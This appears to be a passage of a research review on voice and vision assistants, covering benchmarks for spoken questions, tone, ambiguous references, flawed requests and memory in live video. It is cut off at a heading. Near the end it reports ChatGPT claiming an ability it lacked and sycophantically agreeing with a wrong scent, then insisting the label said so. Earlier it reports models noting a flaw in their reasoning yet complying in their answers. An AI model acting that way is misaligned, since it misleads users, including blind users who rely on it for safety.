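*VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025) tested 21 open models and two proprietary ones, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini-live-2.5-flash, on a benchmark of 10,497 examples for voice assistants. It also gave four of the open models the same questions about images in typed and spoken form, and all four did much worse when the questions were spoken.

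The difference in accuracy can understate how often a model's answer depends on the form of the question, because some questions may go wrong only when typed. A stricter measure looks at each question in both forms:

instability = 1 − (questions right in both forms) / (questions right in at least one form)

This adapts a measure from ImageEval 2026, a competition on images from Arab countries. The competition's spoken questions build on work by Mousi and colleagues about instability between media. Pasa, Najjar and colleagues (2026) explain in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* that each picture in the written task comes with three statements to label as true or false. Instability in this task is the share of items with at least one right label that also have a wrong one.

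The last column gives only the minimum instability implied by VoiceAssistant-Eval's published accuracies, because they can't be used to tell which questions a model got right in both forms.

| Model | Typed question | Spoken question | Lowest possible instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 59.2% | 42.9% | 27.5% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 53.9% | 34.9% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 53.1% | 31.0% | 41.6% |
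| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 50.4% | 34.0% | 32.5% |

*VoiceAssistant-Eval* used synthetic voices and kept the versions that Whisper transcribed most accurately, so background noise cannot explain these drops. Part of the drop probably comes from the specialist questions taken from the MMMU benchmark, which were never meant to be spoken. Their formulas had to become phrases such as "two r times sine of pi".

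The spoken versions also include the answer options. *Spoken question answering for visual queries* (2025) tested this separately and found that one model's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 54.8% when a synthetic voice read the options and instructions as well as the question. Options are often only a word or two, so a small mistake can change the answer. People rarely read a list of options to an assistant, so the table probably overstates the loss for everyday requests.

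The loss persists with more natural requests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that receive video from a wearable camera. All except Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, despite that model's large drop on the exam questions, showed a better understanding of safety when questions were typed than when they were spoken. Closed commercial models lost less than some of the open ones.

### When a transcript helps

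AlDahoul and Zaki compared the transcribe-first pipeline with direct audio input on spoken questions about pictures. Each question had three spoken options, so guessing would score about 33%.

| System | What the answering model received | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sound | 97.4% | 78.0% |
| Chirp 3, then Gemini 3.5 Flash | Transcript | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| Whisper-1, then GPT-4o | Transcript | 90.6% | 79.4% |
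| Gemma-4-12B | Sound | 82.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B, used twice | Its own transcript | 85.6% | 68.4% |
| Gemma-4-4B | Sound | 71.6% | 47.6% |

The best English result came from direct audio and the best Arabic result from a pipeline. The two Gemini rows can't show how much of this is due to the transcript, because the pipeline also answers with a newer model. The Gemma-4-12B rows give a fairer comparison. That model's Arabic transcripts were full of mistakes, but it scored 18 points higher answering from them than from the audio.

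AlDahoul and Zaki conclude that Gemma can hear the Arabic question but has trouble combining the sound with the picture. This is consistent with Wang, Hou and colleagues' results on logic puzzles, where models did better after stating the facts they had heard or seen. But transcribing first also gives Gemma an extra round of processing. The test also had no version without pictures, so Gemma might have the same trouble with any Arabic speech it has to reason about.

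Some models that accept audio directly seem to make a transcript anyway. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared speech models with pipelines built on the same language model. The literal words emerged in the speech models' internal activations, and the models needed these text representations to answer. In most practical uses, they behaved like more expensive pipelines. They also coped worse with noise, and when it was as loud as the speech, their advantage on clean recordings reversed by up to 7.6%.

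A developer who needs only the words therefore has good reason to prefer a strong transcriber, especially in a language the audio model handles poorly. Direct audio input works better when the answer depends on something other than the words.

### Voices and other sounds

*ReListen* (2026), a method for finding evidence in hour-long recordings, directly tests this advantage by giving a model short excerpts either as audio or as the model's own transcript. On questions about what people had said, the model's scores differed by about two points or less between the two versions. On questions about sounds and voices, it scored 67.9% with the audio and 48.4% with the transcript, using excerpts that annotators had marked as containing the evidence.

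A transcript can label two speakers, but it doesn't show that one of them sounds like a child. If a seven-year-old picks up the phone and asks, "Can I have two spoonfuls?", the assistant should answer differently than it would if a parent asked.

A model that receives the sound may still use it poorly. VoiceAssistant-Eval has 2,692 listening questions about speech, music and other sounds. Its overall listening scores are low partly because they also depend on how natural the spoken reply is and whether it matches the written one. On answer content alone, GPT-4o-Audio scored 49.0%, Step-Audio-2-mini 47.5% and Gemini-live-2.5-flash 39.3%. Step-Audio-2-mini is an open model with 7 billion parameters, so better listening evidently doesn't require a very large language model.

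The developers also sorted Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's errors by cause. In 46% of its listening errors, the model lost track of the recording and effectively made up an answer, sometimes after a fairly short clip. Misheard speech accounted for 16% and misidentified sounds for 15%. Better recognition of speech and sounds alone would therefore not fix many of these errors. The tests used 2025 versions of all four models, so the scores may not hold for newer ones.

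### Stress as a clue to what the speaker means

*StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) tested whether models can use stress to infer meaning. An actor recorded each sentence in at least two ways. For example, stressing "your" in "I didn't take your book" implies that the speaker took someone else's book, while stressing "book" implies that the speaker took something other than a book. The listener chose between two interpretations, so guessing would score 50%.

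| Who or what answered | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Recording | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o | Correct transcript with the stressed words marked | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o after WhiStress | Automatic transcript with stress marks | 83.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Recording | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o-audio | Recording | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Recording | 64.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Recording | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B after training on stress | Recording | 86.2% |

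WhiStress transcribes speech and marks the stressed words. A pipeline built on it beat every direct audio model except the one Yosha and colleagues had trained for the task. So text can carry this information if the transcriber records it. For the parent's question, the transcript would need only a mark on "two".

The trained version of Qwen2-Audio shows that even a small model can learn to use stress. After training on about 17,000 synthetic recordings, it scored 87.6% on a second test with four human speakers, where people scored 89.6%. But the actor in the main test was deliberately conveying a particular meaning. Stress in ordinary requests is often less clear, and the last important word of a phrase tends to carry the main accent anyway, so a parent who stresses "tonight" may not mean anything special by it.

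### Tone that the answer does not reflect

*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) followed tone through four open models, using recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering. Probes on the audio encoders' activations identified the style 82 to 85% of the time, even for Whisper, although transcription doesn't require that information. A pipeline built on Whisper would therefore lose the tone when it writes down the words, not when it processes the sound.

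When the researchers asked the other three models to describe the tone, Qwen2.5-Omni was right 53.7% of the time, Chroma 22.6% and Qwen2-Audio 19.7%. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 94% of the whispered recordings, and Qwen2-Audio only 1%. For the sentence "Go to hell!", Chroma described the tone as angry in all seven styles, even when the speaker was laughing.

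To measure this reliance on words, Koduru and colleagues calculated

content share = NMI(predicted tone, words) / [NMI(predicted tone, words) + NMI(predicted tone, actual style)],

where NMI, or normalised mutual information, is a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely two things are related. A share near 1 means that the predicted tone depends mainly on the words. It was 0.98 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.84 for Chroma and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The measure is biased upwards because there were many more sentences than styles, but the gap between the two Qwen models remained when the researchers grouped the sentences into seven topics.

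The researchers attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's better results to its training to produce speech as well as text, which encourages it to preserve the sound of a voice. This explanation is plausible because the two Qwen models have similar encoders and language models, but they are only one pair, and their training may have differed in other ways.

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, asked how much a recording improves on a plain transcript. They tested four open models on happy, sad, angry and neutral speech, and on sentences that become questions through intonation alone. For comparison, they also gave each model a transcript with a written note of the correct tone:

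share recovered = (score with recording − score with transcript) / (score with transcript and note − score with transcript)

In seven of the 11 usable combinations of a model and a set of recordings, the correct tone was readable in the model's late layers, but the recording still helped less than the written note. Phi-4-multimodal had a different problem with emotion, which its audio encoder mostly failed to preserve. Changing the activations at one layer could push a model towards an answer such as "question", but it also did so when that answer was wrong. This is evidence that the activations affect the answer, but the method does not yet fix the problem.

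Something about the text version of the tests in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) may have put the models at a disadvantage, so the results may overstate how well they use the voice. MiniCPM-o identified a speaker's intent 87.0% of the time from speech and 25.2% from text. But its score for choosing how a text continues was also far lower from text (22.7% against 99.1%), although the words alone should be a great help in that task. The paper notes that answer formatting contributed to the differences, and 257 of Qwen2.5-Omni's text answers were counted as wrong because software could not interpret them.

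*When Text Misleads* (2026) describes a safer way to build such tests. The method starts with what a reader would conclude from a dialogue's transcript, then adds some questions for which the voice changes that conclusion and others for which it doesn't. A model that always trusts the words, or always distrusts them, cannot do well on both kinds.

Recent commercial systems appear to have the same weakness. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, a June 2026 study by Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, examines GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Qwen3.5 Omni. Liberman (2026) draws attention to the study in *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*. Until assistants use stress more reliably, the parent can put the contrast into words by asking, "Can he have two spoonfuls, or only one?"

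## Working out which object or goal the user means

An assistant can receive every word of a request correctly and still not know what the words refer to. If a parent photographs two bottles of fever syrup and asks "Is this the one I need?", "this" could mean either bottle. Similarly, if someone films a football match and asks what "that player" is doing, the assistant has to work out which player they mean. It also has to notice when a request cannot work as worded, for example because the object it mentions isn't in the picture.

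### Four ways to respond

People handle an unclear reference differently depending on the scene. If a friend asks what "that person" is wearing and only one person stands out, most of us would describe the clothes, but in a crowd we would ask which person. *AQUA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) tests this choice with 3,600 questions about photographs, divided equally among four levels of ambiguity, each with one expected response.

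| Level | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no ambiguity | "What food is on the baking tray?" (one tray in view) | Answer |
| 1: one obvious candidate | "What toppings are on this?" (a hot dog dominates the picture) | Infer from context what "this" means, state it, then answer |
| 2: two or three candidates | "What is this player doing right now?" (one baseball player runs, another fields) | Answer for each candidate |
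| 3: many candidates | "What shape is this furniture?" (a room full of sofas and tables) | Ask which one |

GPT-5 wrote the questions and the reference answers, and the smaller GPT-5-mini filtered them. Two people then had to approve each test item and its level.

### Finding the object that stands out

To sort the photographs, Jang and Kim scored how much each object stands out. They describe the score as a weighted combination of the object's "area ratio" (weight 0.7) and its "normalized distance to the image center" (weight 0.3), and an object counts as salient above 0.6. Photos with exactly one salient object supplied Level 1, those with two or three supplied Level 2, and those with five or more supplied Level 3. The paper gives no formula, but a literal reading would be

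salience = 0.7 × (object's area / picture's area) + 0.3 × (distance from centre / greatest possible distance)

Suppose the hot dog fills half of its picture, close to the centre, and a paper cup stands near a corner. These measurements are invented.

| Object | Share of the picture | Distance from centre | Score as worded | Score using 1 − distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot dog | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
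| Paper cup | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

As the score is worded, the cup gains points for being near the edge, and the hot dog misses the threshold. Jang and Kim presumably meant to give points for closeness to the centre, in which case the hot dog passes and the cup scores far lower.

The area term is also puzzling. Even with the corrected position term, an object in the exact centre must fill 43% of the picture to reach 0.6, and five sofas can hardly all do that. Perhaps the researchers divided each object's area by that of the largest object. Because of the human check, the test labels do not depend on the score alone, but another team could not repeat the sorting from the description.

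### How the models responded

GPT-5-mini graded each reply on whether the picture supported what it said and whether it used the expected strategy. Factual errors don't affect the strategy grade. A model that answered everything directly would score 25% on strategy, because only its Level 0 replies would count as correct.

| Model | Supported by the picture | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Expected strategy overall |
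|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 89.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5, told the strategies | 99.2% | 94.6% | 59.0% | 10.7% | 4.8% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.9% | 99.0% | 5.2% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told the strategies | 94.1% | 99.1% | 8.0% | 10.7% | 30.1% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 79.9% | 97.1% | 0.1% | 33.3% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B after training | 81.1% | 99.6% | 77.0% | 82.2% | 86.3% | 86.3% |

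GPT-5 almost always described something that was actually in the picture, but it hardly ever listed alternatives or asked which object the user meant. Explaining the four strategies in the prompt raised its overall score to 42.3%, with most of the gain at Level 1. In a smaller test, GPT-5 judged and revised its own replies over ten rounds. It then scored 64.3% overall but only 19% at Level 3.

Training worked much better. Jang and Kim first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on example replies, which brought it to 83.8%, and then applied reinforcement learning with only 60 more examples. A reply earned 1 point for the right strategy, 0.7 if it used the right strategy but misdescribed the picture, and 0 for the wrong strategy, even if it described the picture accurately. The results reflect this emphasis on strategy over accuracy. The trained model chose the expected response far more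 often than GPT-5, but about 19% of its replies contained something the picture did not support, compared with 1.6% of GPT-5's.

### What the strategy score measures

The near-zero results at Level 1 partly reflect how the replies were worded. GPT-5-mini was instructed to "Ignore the question completely" and classify each reply by its form. A reply counts as Level 1 only if it explains what the ambiguous word refers to. "It has mustard and ketchup on it" is a correct, natural answer to the question about the hot dog, but these rules put it at Level 0, which counts as a failure. The prompt that explained the strategies told models to name the object first, which would account for GPT-5's jump from 0.7% to 59.0%.

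Naming the object has some value because it lets the user catch a wrong guess. But Jang and Kim's study of human preferences gives no reason to score the two levels separately, since it combined both into a single option, answering directly. GPT-5's overall score would be about 48% if all its Level 1 replies counted as correct.

That study also shows how uncertain the other labels are. Three people chose a strategy for each of 200 test questions, 50 per level. Their majority choice matched the label for 50 questions at Level 0 and 48 at Level 1, but for only 32 at each of Levels 2 and 3. People differed over whether to list three or four candidates or ask a clarifying question, and over whether one object stood out enough to answer about. When asked "What color is this?" about a scene with sky, rocks, grass and a horse, the trained model gave the horse's colour and was marked wrong. The label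 required a clarifying question, though many people would probably have assumed the horse too.

The trained Qwen model matched the labels at Levels 2 and 3 more than 80% of the time, while the human majority matched them 64% of the time. The model has apparently learned conventions of the dataset that people only partly share. Disagreement between people and the labels cannot explain GPT-5's scores, though, because GPT-5 used the expected strategy in fewer than 1% of cases at both levels, where people usually did want a list or a question.

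Another odd rule in Level 3 is that the reply must not list the options. "Do you mean the sofa or the coffee table?" could therefore fail, although it is easier to answer than "Which furniture do you mean?"

### The same failure in 2026 models

In *Seeing is not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a looser rule that avoids most of these disputes. When several objects fit a question such as "What color is the car?", a reply counts as correct if it either covers the candidates or asks which one the user means. They gave five models 457 ambiguous questions under four conditions. The table shows how often each model followed the rule.

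| Model | Question only | Told to list candidates first | Candidates marked on the picture | Marked, and told to inspect, judge and decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 45.1% | 0.7% | 88.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.5% | 44.7% | 9.8% | 91.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.0% | 37.0% | 5.0% | 87.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

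When given only the question, the models committed to a single answer at least 95.8% of the time. Marking the candidate cars hardly helped four of the models, so failing to see the other cars was not the main obstacle. Many replies even listed several cars of different colours and then gave one colour as the answer.

In the final condition, the models had to inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fitted, and then decide how to reply. On 330 further questions with only one possible object, they still answered directly at least 99% of the time, so they had not started asking about everything. Dai and colleagues credit the structured procedure for the gain, but some of it may come from the models being told that they may list the possibilities or ask instead of answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the GPT-5 series have since had successors, which neither of these tests covers.

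Variation in a model's answers can indicate that a question is ambiguous. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) shortened questions about computer-generated scenes so that, for example, "the yellow metal object" became "the metal object" when both a metal cube and a metal sphere were present. Over several sampled answers, every model, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, varied more on the ambiguous questions than on matched questions with one correct answer. An assistant could answer a question several times internally and ask for clarification if its answers differ. The scenes are a favourable case, because the ambiguity is exact and the candidates have different shapes. The method would also miss a question that a model consistently answers about the same wrong object.

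### Recognising an ambiguous question

Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied the detection step by itself in *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions*. A question has what they call "focus ambiguity" when its words could refer to more than one region of the picture. They collected 5,500 questions and outlined every region each could refer to. The ambiguous questions had a median of three regions.

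In a sample of 265 ambiguous questions, 61.5% involved several objects of the same kind, such as two mirrors. Another 31% involved objects of different kinds, usually because the question was vague. This second type made up 89% of the ambiguous questions from blind and low-vision people, who often ask "What is this?" If a blind person asks "What is the cleaning product?" about a photo of two bottles, for example, a confident answer about the wrong bottle could lead them to wash dishes with window cleaner.

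Models did poorly even when the prompt defined this ambiguity and asked whether a question had it. GPT-4o's best accuracy was 69.6%, when it was told to think step by step. InternVL2-76B reached 56.7%, barely above the 56% it would get by always replying "unambiguous". Molmo-7B had the opposite bias and, with the simplest prompt, called 99.5% of the questions ambiguous. Finding all the regions was even harder. The best system scored 24.3 out of 100 on a standard measure that compares predicted outlines with the correct ones.

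Chen and colleagues suggest that an assistant could highlight the possible regions and let the user click on one. This would work well for sighted users, since pointing takes less effort than describing. Blind users would need the assistant to describe the choices in words.

### Training a model to ask

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to resolve ambiguity through conversation in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*. Their benchmark, ClearVQA, covers unclear references, unclear goals, and misspellings that change the meaning of a question. They used GPT-4 to make clear questions with known answers vaguer, so that they would know what the user meant.

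GPT-4 also played the user and could reply only yes or no, so the model had to guess the user's intention and propose it, as in "Are you asking in which major city the woman is most likely sitting outdoors?" After three wrong guesses, the model discarded the exchange and answered the original question.

The researchers trained two sizes of an open model, LLaVA-1.5, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. The better reply was a clarifying question if the user's question was ambiguous and a direct answer if it was clear. Jang and Kim criticise this approach as a rigid choice between answering and asking. The approach has no option to list two answers, but it does penalise needless questions.

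On the ambiguous questions, the larger trained model scored 31.6 when it had to answer directly and 37.9 when it could ask a clarifying question first. Replacing that exchange with a caption of the picture gave 33.3, so most of the gain came from learning what the user meant, not from the extra text. On 400 human-written ambiguous questions, asking raised the score from 35.3 to 39.7. These gains are modest, partly because the model sometimes can't answer the question even after it has been clarified.

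Jang and Kim also tested what happens after a clarifying question. GPT-5 wrote a one-sentence hint for each of 100 Level 3 items, such as that the player in question was lying on the ground in the foreground. With these hints, their trained Qwen model answered 80% of the items correctly, and a trained 2-billion-parameter InternVL3 model answered 73% correctly. They did not test the original models with the hints, so these figures do not show whether strategy training helped. A real user might also reply less precisely than GPT-5 did.

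The wording of a clarifying question determines how much work the user has to do. Volunteers found the trained LLaVA's questions clearer than those of GPT-4o, which tended to ask for more context without suggesting what the user might mean. A yes-or-no question is easy to answer, but the assistant may have to ask several. If it named two or three candidates, one question would often be enough.

### When asking costs too much

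Jian and colleagues measured how well models decide when to ask for clarification, using equal numbers of clear and ambiguous questions. Their larger model asked for clarification on 54% of the ambiguous questions, and 94% of its requests were justified. For GPT-4o, prompted to ask when unsure, the figures were 44% and 71%.

Ambiguous questions are much rarer in practice than in this test. When Chen and colleagues labelled 4,440 questions from two existing collections, they found only 165 with focus ambiguity, or 3.7%. To see what this does to the results, one can first work out how often a model asks about a clear question. In an equal mixture, that rate is

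needless questions / clear questions = share of ambiguous questions asked about × (1 − share justified) / share justified

This gives 3.5% for the trained model and 18.5% for GPT-4o. The table applies both rates to 1,000 questions of which 37 are ambiguous.

| Model | Justified clarifying questions | Needless clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20 | 34 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to ask | 16 | 178 |

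So even the careful model would ask more needless questions than useful ones. The estimate is rough because it combines two datasets and the 3.7% excludes unclear goals and misspellings. Still, a model that looks cautious on a balanced test could be tiresome in daily use.

The right amount of asking depends on what a mistake would cost. If p is the chance that the model's best guess about the user's meaning is wrong, it should ask when

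p × cost of acting on the wrong guess > cost of asking

If the user could mean either of two similar mugs on a table, a wrong guess does almost no harm and a question would be irritating, but if the objects are medicine bottles, even a small chance of a wrong guess justifies asking. The assistant can also answer and state its assumption, which burdens the user less than a question. For the parent, describing both bottles would cover both readings of "this" in one turn and leave only the child's age to settle.

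### Requests with an unstated flaw

Some requests have no workable interpretation because they assume something false about the image. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 654 requests that sound normal but conflict with the accompanying image. They did not warn the models about the conflict.

| Flaw | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 142 | Wash the frying pan from the front burner (there is no pan) |
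| Several possible objects | 82 | Turn off the computer and put it away (there are two laptops) |
| Contradiction | 272 | Find the lipstick's brand (the page title gives MAC, the details give Petansy) |
| Infeasible goal | 158 | Clean a marble statue safely with the tools shown (vinegar and steel wool) |

Another model, o1-mini, judged whether each reply raised the flaw, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human experts. The first column below shows how often models raised the flaw unprompted. For the second, the researchers asked a direct yes-or-no question about the flaw, such as whether the object was present. For the last two, the request allowed or required the model to ask a clarifying question.

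| Model | Raised the flaw unprompted | Correct when asked directly | Allowed to ask | Required to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.5% | 83.5% | 32.8% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 65.1% | 58.2% | 96.3% |
| o4-mini | 34.7% | 90.7% | 35.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 62.6% | 60.3% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.8% | 63.8% | 57.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5% | 43.0% | 53.4% | 62.9% |
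| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 10.2% | 38.8% | 25.2% | 49.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.5% | 46.6% | 80.3% | 66.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision-4B | 16.7% | 61.2% | 11.5% | 46.9% |

Yan and colleagues conclude from the second column that the models have the necessary skills but do not use them unprompted. The evidence for this is stronger for some models than for others. Every item is flawed, so the correct answer appears to be the same throughout each category, such as "no" for whether the object is present and "yes" for whether the page contains a contradiction. A model that tends to say "no" will therefore do well in one category and badly in another. Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows this pattern, with 96.5% on missing objects and 3.3% on contradictions. The conclusion is safer for o3 and o4-mini, which scored at least 75% in all four categories. GPT-4o did slightly worse on contradictions when asked directly (28.7%) than when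 it had to raise them itself (32.4%), so it probably did fail to notice the contradictions.

### Noticing the problem and complying anyway

The researchers next prompted the models to write their reasoning in one marked section and their final answer in another. GPT-4o mentioned the flaw in 40.9% of its reasoning sections but in only 17.7% of its final answers. The figures for o3 were 28.0% and 13.5%. The gap was widest for contradictions, which GPT-4o noted in 44.5% of its reasoning sections and 7.0% of its final answers. The smallest open models showed almost no gap because they seldom detected the flaw.

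Yan and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for doing what users ask and so discourages objections. This explanation is plausible, but they did not vary the training to test it. The format may also have contributed, because a model that has already described the contradiction in its reasoning might treat it as settled and put only the requested brand in the answer section. That is still a failure in any app that hides the reasoning, because the user sees only "MAC".

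A system prompt that described the assistant as cautious and put correctness above compliance raised o3's overall score by 14.8 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 15.2. On ambiguous references, however, o3's score fell by 1.2 points and GPT-4o's by 6.5. Telling a model that it may object evidently does not make it more likely to check whether several objects in the image match the user's description.

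When allowed to ask a question, GPT-4o did so in 52.4% of cases and o3 in only 13.8%, although nearly all of o3's questions were relevant to the flaw. Requiring a question raised both models above 94%, which is strong evidence that they can find the problem once they have to look for something to ask about.

These results do not show that assistants should always ask first. All 654 requests had a flaw, so no model could lose points for asking a needless question, and a model that is required to ask will do so needlessly on every ordinary request. The scores in this condition are also less certain, because agreement between o1-mini and the human experts fell from 0.94 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Sometimes a statement is a better reply than a question. The user with the marble statue needs a warning about the vinegar, and the lipstick shopper needs to know that the page contradicts itself.

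Newer benchmarks also require more than a refusal to go along with the request. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) uses questions that assume an object is in the picture when it isn't. To pass, a reply has to reject the assumption or say that the object is missing. If the picture shows a bench but no dog, "No" fails as an answer to "Is the dog to the left of the bench?" This rule makes sense because a user who hears only "No" may look for the dog on the right.

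*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the broader test on 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its 3,146 items are academic questions with pictures, altered to include flaws such as vague wording, contradictions and partly hidden images. On average, the models pointed out 33.2% of the flaws. A model that corrected a flaw without mentioning it got no credit, so some replies that counted as failures may have been useful.

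When the models did object, their replies were good. GPT-5.1 pointed out only 31.7% of the flaws, but its corrections, clarifying questions and refusals averaged 1.95 out of 2 for usefulness. The Qwen3-VL models objected most often, in 53 to 60% of cases, but diagnosed the flaw less precisely than GPT-5.1. Because the test contains no requests without flaws, it is unclear whether the Qwen3-VL models are better at recognizing flawed requests or just more likely to object to any request.

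## Keeping track of a conversation and a changing scene

In a conversation or a live video, the meaning of a request also depends on what came before it. *Gemini* (2023), Google's first report on its Gemini models, gives an example in which someone making an omelette sends photos with spoken questions. The person asks whether the omelette looks ready, and the model replies that it is almost ready and can be flipped. They then ask "Why is it not ready?" without a new photo, so the model has to rely on the previous one. The next question, "What about now?", comes with a new photo but doesn't mention the omelette or the word "ready".

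An assistant that helps with a longer task has to keep track of earlier pictures, what "it" currently refers to, the steps the user has finished and the position of anything that has moved. In a live-video example from *Don't Pause! Every prediction matters in a streaming video* (2026), the user says only "same" to refer to a skillet from an earlier request. An assistant that has kept the video but lost that request can't identify the object to watch.

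### How frames enter and leave the context

A live assistant usually works from still frames that software takes from the camera at regular intervals. If a frame arrives every Δ seconds and an action is visible for d seconds, where d is shorter than Δ, then

chance that a frame shows the action = d / Δ

At one frame per second, a pinch of salt visible for 0.4 seconds has a 40% chance of appearing in a frame.

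The language model's context, the tokens it can process at once, is also limited. If each frame takes 256 visual tokens, as a picture does in Gemma 3, an hour of video at one frame per second takes 3,600 × 256 = 921,600 tokens. Developers therefore remove older frames, often with a sliding window that keeps only the most recent ones.

*GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether a model can coach someone through tasks such as cooking, assembly or exercise. At each test moment, the model normally receives the last 60 seconds of video and the full text of what the assistant has said so far. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.3 out of 100 with 30 seconds of video, 44.8 with 60 seconds and 47.6 with 120 seconds, but 120 seconds used twice as many tokens as the standard 60. In a separate comparison, checking the video every two seconds instead of every second lowered Gemini's score from 47.9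 to 40.8, which the researchers attribute to missed fast actions.

### How a correct answer goes out of date

Suppose the parent with the two bottles of fever syrup switches to live video, and the assistant has the same 60-second window and full text history.

| Time | What happens | Where the right bottle is | What the model still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The labels face the camera. The parent asks which bottle is for a seven-year-old, and the assistant replies, "The one on the right." | Right | Frames of both labels |
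| 0:20 | The parent lifts the bottles to wipe the table and puts them back the other way round, labels facing away. | Left | Frames of the labels and of the swap |
| 1:40 | The parent asks, "So it's the one on the right?" | Left | The words "The one on the right" and frames of two bottles from behind |

At 1:40, "Yes" is wrong, though it is consistent with everything left in the model's context. That context still includes the assistant's earlier statement, but no longer includes the frames that supported it or the frames that showed the swap. Text dominance could cause the same error even with the labels in view, because the model might follow its old answer over the current picture.

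If the assistant had said "the one with the purple cap", its answer would have stayed true after the swap. At 1:40, the best reply is to ask the parent to turn the labels towards the camera.

### Long conversations with many pictures

Keeping more material does not fully solve the problem. *MemLens* (2026) tested 27 vision-language models and seven systems with a separate memory on 789 questions about multi-session conversations containing pictures. The conversations ranged from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Models that received the whole conversation did well when it was short and worse as it grew. The memory systems were steadier, but they lost visual detail because they compressed pictures when storing them. For example, the stored note "two bottles of fever syrup" omits the age ranges. Most systems scored below 30% on questions that required combining several sessions.

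Models also struggle with much shorter conversations. *MultiVerse* (2025) tested 18 models on dialogues averaging four turns, 647 in total, and even the strongest models, including GPT-4o, succeeded only about half the time. The dialogues include difficult mathematics and coding, so some of the failures have nothing to do with memory. But the earlier turns did matter, since smaller and weaker models did significantly better when they received the full dialogue.

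### Live video with eight blind or low-vision people

Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, observed six blind people and two with low vision using the live video mode that OpenAI released in December 2024. The study covered nine scenarios. Four were about objects, such as finding the apple juice with the fewest calories, and five were about places, such as finding an umbrella in a room or describing the surroundings to a driver.

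ChatGPT did well when the scene was still and the answer was in view. It correctly picked the bar with the most cocoa from three chocolate bars labelled 70%, 55% and 65%. When glare hid a label, it told the participant to tilt the bar away from the light, and then it read the label. With a photo-based app like those in the earlier studies, the participant would have had to take another picture.

ChatGPT did much worse when the user or the camera moved. All eight participants tried and failed to get continuous descriptions. One said he would rotate a spice bottle and asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the main label. It agreed, then stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round. Another participant asked "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before finding it.

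The system spoke only in reply to the user, so it could not keep a promise to speak up later. Yet when a participant said he doubted it would describe anything new unless he asked, it told him he did not need to ask. Claiming an ability it lacked is the opposite error to replying "I can't view images" when a photo has arrived, and it is more dangerous for someone who is walking and takes silence to mean that the way is clear.

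ChatGPT's directions were mostly inaccurate or unclear. It told one woman there was a staircase behind her, although the camera was pointing forward and there was no staircase there. It told another that the lift should be behind a wooden door, then said it had assumed this from typical building layouts. Visual descriptions could still help people who combined them with their own senses. A participant with some usable sight couldn't make out a building's glass doors, so ChatGPT told her to head for the bright area, and she reached the entrance.

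ChatGPT also sent people back to places they had already searched, and told one participant to turn around when she already had. Chang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of precise spatial memory. The frames that showed the turn may have left the context, or the model may have had them and misjudged the direction. ChatGPT also asked participants to look for signs or read a label after they had said they were blind, which lost frames can't explain.

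In one case, ChatGPT correctly identified the scent of two spray bottles as ruby grapefruit. When the participant asked whether it was peppermint citrus, ChatGPT agreed, and it later insisted that peppermint citrus was printed on the label.

The study gives no success rates, and participants could ask the researchers for help. It shows how one early system failed, but not how often current systems fail.

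### Speaking at the right moment

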